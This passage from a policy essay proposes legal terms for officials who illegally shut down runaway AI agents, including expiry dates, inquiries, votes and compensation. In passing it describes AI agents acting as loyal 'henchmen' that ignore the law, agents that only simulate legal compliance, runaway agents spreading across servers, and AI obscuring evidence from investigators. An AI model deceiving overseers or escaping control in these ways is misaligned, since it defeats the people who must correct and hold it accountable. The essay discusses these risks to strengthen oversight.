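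AI agents cannot go to prison, and unlike the officials who opposed President Bush's surveillance programme in 2004, they have no careers to give up in protest. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their boss and obey the law mainly to keep him out of trouble. If he has immunity, they have little reason to obey the law. Even a president who faces almost no legal risk has depended on officers who do, and AI could end that dependence.

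O'Keefe adds that a wicked employee can do only limited harm, but one AI system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. Rozenshtein, who once worked in the Justice Department, remembers how hard the federal bureaucracy was to govern. He suggests that its friction, including slow procedures and experts who disagree, may help protect the country from tyranny.

AI agents would also disrupt how indemnity works. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deprive a prisoner of medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages even though the prisoner could not have sued the state. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived and the state is immune.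 Since nobody is liable, the state has no damages to reimburse.

A server's owner could face the same problem if a government AI agent wiped the wrong machine during the shutdown. Congress could prevent this by requiring a named human to answer for everything the agent does on that person's orders. This is an inference from the prison example.

O'Keefe and colleagues instead want the law to require AI agents in sensitive government jobs to refuse illegal actions, even when their superiors order them. This would restore some of the resistance that human staff provide, but only if the agents really obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that, unless someone can verify compliance, the policy may reward agents that only simulate it. O'Keefe concedes that laws will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them.

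Law-following agents would also refuse to help an official who was right to break the law. They would not cut off the data centre in Virginia without authority, even to save the hospitals. This may be an advantage, because humans would have to do it themselves, knowing that they were liable. But humans might be too slow if the runaway agents were spreading within minutes. In that case the government would need legal authority in advance, so that a law-following agent could act at once.

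### Would another arrangement work better?

Advance authorisation is the best way to handle emergencies that legislators can foresee. Some countries already have it. Perez describes a Vietnamese law, in force since March 2026, that lets government agencies require the suspension of an AI system after a serious incident. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in practice, because it is spread across the whole government.

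The proposed American AI Kill Switch Act would require an audit to check that the company had obeyed an order. But the text published by the US House of Representatives sets no expiry date for an order and no deadline for the report to Congress. It does not require a vote or offer compensation.

Perez proposes orders that would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that they were necessary. They could apply to cloud companies and others who control the infrastructure. Each order would include reasons and the conditions for restarting the system, and the people affected could get a prompt review.

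For emergency declarations in general, Rozenshtein suggests expiry after 30 or 60 days unless they are renewed. He admits that a president could veto such a limit or interpret it narrowly. Renewal can also become a habit, as it has under the economic emergency law of 1977. An expiry date is still valuable because it requires the executive to act to keep the power, instead of requiring Congress to act to end it.

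No statute will provide for every emergency or cover servers abroad, so officials may still break the law, and Congress will have to decide what to do about those who do.

Under O'Keefe's proposal, Congress would by default prohibit the government from using AI in the areas most open to abuse, which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and military deployments at home. The president could request an exception for a particular system by describing its safeguards, users and test results. Congress would then vote on that system, and could make its approval expire on a set date or lapse if officials ignored a safeguard. Employees who wilfully broke the ban and suppliers who wilfully helped them would face civil and criminal penalties.

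This would limit what the official could do with the model he copied, but it would not give him power to shut down the runaway agents. The main objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. O'Keefe accepts this but thinks it would be disastrous to automate the executive without closer oversight. In an emergency, an official who needed an unapproved system that night could not wait for a vote. He might also call its use a test, which O'Keefe would exempt, though O'Keefe says the law would have to define testing carefully.

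Another option is an automatic inquiry whenever the government forces an AI system offline. This would cover officials who claim to have acted lawfully, as most have done since Lincoln's time. But an inquiry alone does not compensate anyone or decide whether to excuse the official, and it cannot begin if nobody knows about the shutdown. Perez reports that California and Connecticut now protect safety staff at leading AI developers when they report catastrophic dangers. Government and cloud company employees who reported an illegal shutdown would need similar protection.

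Congress could also refuse relief in every case. This would not encourage anyone to break the law, and it would suit Walzer's moral politician, who accepts punishment. But most officials are less noble, and would tend to let the disaster happen, hide the breach, or find a lawyer who would say it was legal.

These arrangements work better together. Congress should authorise domestic shutdowns in advance, with an expiry date, and start an inquiry after every one. It should consider approval afterwards only for breaches that lawmakers failed to foresee.

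### Terms for the shutdown

Congress could set the terms for that approval in a general statute before any emergency. The table lists the terms for the official's case and shows which come from the sources. The combination of terms and the exact deadlines are inferences from the record.

| When | Term | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | Write down the evidence and the reasons | Part source, part inference |
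| That night | Preserve the logs and a copy of the agents | Source |
| Within 3 days | Tell Congress and the public | Part source, part inference |
| After 7 days | End any measure that no law authorises | Part source, part inference |
| Within 60 days | Finish an independent technical inquiry | Part source, part inference |
| Within 90 days | Vote on each act separately | Inference |
| After 90 days | Official stays liable if the vote fails or never happens | Part source, part inference |
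| From the first week | Compensate those harmed | Inference |
| In the approving statute | Grant no power for the future | Inference |
| Always | Refuse to excuse certain acts | Inference |

### The night of the shutdown

The official should first write down what he knows, who told him, what the company said, and why no lawful step would work in time. He should sign this record and send it to someone outside his department, such as a judge. Perez wants shutdown orders to state their reasons, and the rest of this advice is an inference from the Danish Prime Minister's missing text messages. A record made at the time stops him from inventing a better reason later. It can still mislead if he includes only the evidence that supports him, so he should attach the company's objections in its own words. If only minutes are left, a recorded telephone call would be enough.

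He should also order everyone involved to preserve their logs and, if there is time, a copy of the agents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to keep the weights and the system's operating data after a shutdown order. Preserving these records protects the evidence for both sides, since the company may want to prove its agents were harmless. Someone could steal or release the preserved copy, so the court that holds the weights should hold the copy too.

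### The first ninety days

Within three days, the official should tell Congress and the public what he did and that he had no clear authority for it. Gross's model requires the admission. The three-day deadline is an inference from the surveillance programme, which stayed secret for four years. It is not especially demanding. Perez notes that California requires leading AI developers to disclose, within 24 hours, incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will do so from January 2027.

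The official may reply that disclosure would help any agents still at large, which could read the news. He could at first give the technical details only to a congressional committee, but the statute should set the date when they become public. Committee members must be able to consult lawyers and technical experts, which Senator Rockefeller could not do in 2003.

After seven days, the data centre should come back online and anyone still using the copied weights should stop, unless a law authorises them to continue. The idea of an expiry comes from Perez, and the seven-day period comes from Britain's Civil Contingencies Act. The time limit prevents a one-night emergency from becoming a permanent shutdown. Seven days would be too short if dormant copies of the agents remained in the data centre, and Congress would then have to pass a temporary law to extend the limit.

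An independent inquiry should report before Congress votes. India's legislature in 1919 and Denmark's parliament in 2020 both voted before an inquiry had reported. Early accounts of AI incidents can be badly wrong. In July 2026, according to Perez, the initial account of the attack on Hugging Face described a single AI system that strayed while pursuing its goal in a test. Five weeks later, outside investigators reported that hundreds of agents had taken part. A legislature that voted in the first week would have misunderstood what it was forgiving.

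The inquiry should work in two stages. One group of experts would be given only what the official knew that night and decide whether he acted reasonably. A second group would then examine the agents and work out what they would have done. This design is an inference from the experiments on outcome bias. It would reduce that bias only partly, because the first group would have seen the news.

The inquiry could also fail because it depends on the AI company or its products. Perez quotes a warning in Anthropic's safety policy that AI systems may one day do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be very good at obscuring evidence. The investigators therefore shouldn't rely on the company's model to examine its own agents. O'Keefe proposes an AI research office for Congress, with security-cleared experts and separate staff for the majority and minority parties. He designed it to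 assess systems before the government uses them, but it could do this work too.

Congress should then vote separately on the data centre, the weights and the foreign servers, so that a dispute over one act does not stall the rest, as it did in 1861. It could also respond to each act differently. It might ratify the cut-off in Virginia but refuse to excuse the copying of the weights, because the official could have asked a judge for a warrant by telephone. For the foreign servers, it could protect the technicians from American lawsuits without calling the operation lawful.

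Any protection should apply only if the official acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and a court should decide whether he did. Legislators may still vote with their party or reward the official because nothing terrible happened. Separate votes cannot prevent that, but they make it easier for voters to see what each legislator excused.

### If Congress says no, or nothing

If Congress rejects an act or fails to vote within ninety days, the official should remain liable for it. Gross's model has the same default. The deadline is an inference from the steel seizure, which continued while Congress did nothing. The limitations period for victims' lawsuits should not start until the ninety days are over, or Congress could reduce the time victims have to sue by waiting.

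American law would weaken this term because it protects federal officials from many lawsuits. The statute might need its own sanction, such as a modest fine and a ban on holding office. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law already disqualifies some lawbreakers from government jobs.

None of this would apply to a president who is immune, so the statute should require a cabinet member to sign the order and be legally responsible for it. The process could also be unfair to an official who acted rightly if congressional leaders refused to schedule a vote. A minority of members should therefore be able to force one.

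### Compensation and its limits

Payments to those harmed should begin in the first week and should not depend on the vote. This is an inference from the British tribunal of 1923 and the quick agreement with Danish mink farmers. Early payment would protect people with too little political influence to win compensation later. Patients, cloud customers and the owners of the foreign servers should all be able to claim. The AI company should get nothing if the inquiry finds that its agents were dangerous, and the government could try to recover its costs from the company.

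The obvious weakness is the cost of compensation, since shutting down a large data centre could harm thousands of businesses. Congress might then limit their claims to save money, as Parliament did in 1920. Small claimants may also struggle with the paperwork, as many importers have with their tariff refunds, so fixed payments would suit them better.

### What the approval must not do

The approving statute should cover only what the official has already done and declare that nobody may cite it as authority for another shutdown, though no wording can stop later officials from citing the fact that Congress forgave this one. Congress should debate any permanent power in a separate bill, which it failed to do in 1933 and 2008. The statute should also require agencies to delete their copies of the weights and dismantle any monitoring they set up that night, because Rozenshtein expects such systems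 to outlast the crisis that justified them.

An official should never be able to seek approval for torture or for deliberately killing people who pose no threat. Nor should Congress excuse him for obstructing an election, a court or Congress itself, using the seized model against political opponents, or falsifying the record. Gross, by contrast, would let the public approve anything. One reason for the limit is that an official who has interfered with the people judging him cannot rely on their approval. The limit also stops officials from thinking that a large enough emergency will excuse whatever they do.

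The case is harder if he cuts power to a whole region to stop the agents, and hospital patients die as a result. He did not set out to kill them, so his act would not be on the list, but Congress should demand much stronger proof of necessity than it would for a data centre.

A later Congress could repeal the list. Courts would then have to rely on the Constitution, which prevents Congress from ratifying what it could not have authorised beforehand. Congress would therefore be unable to approve cancelling an election, but it might still be able to excuse an official who had falsified the record.
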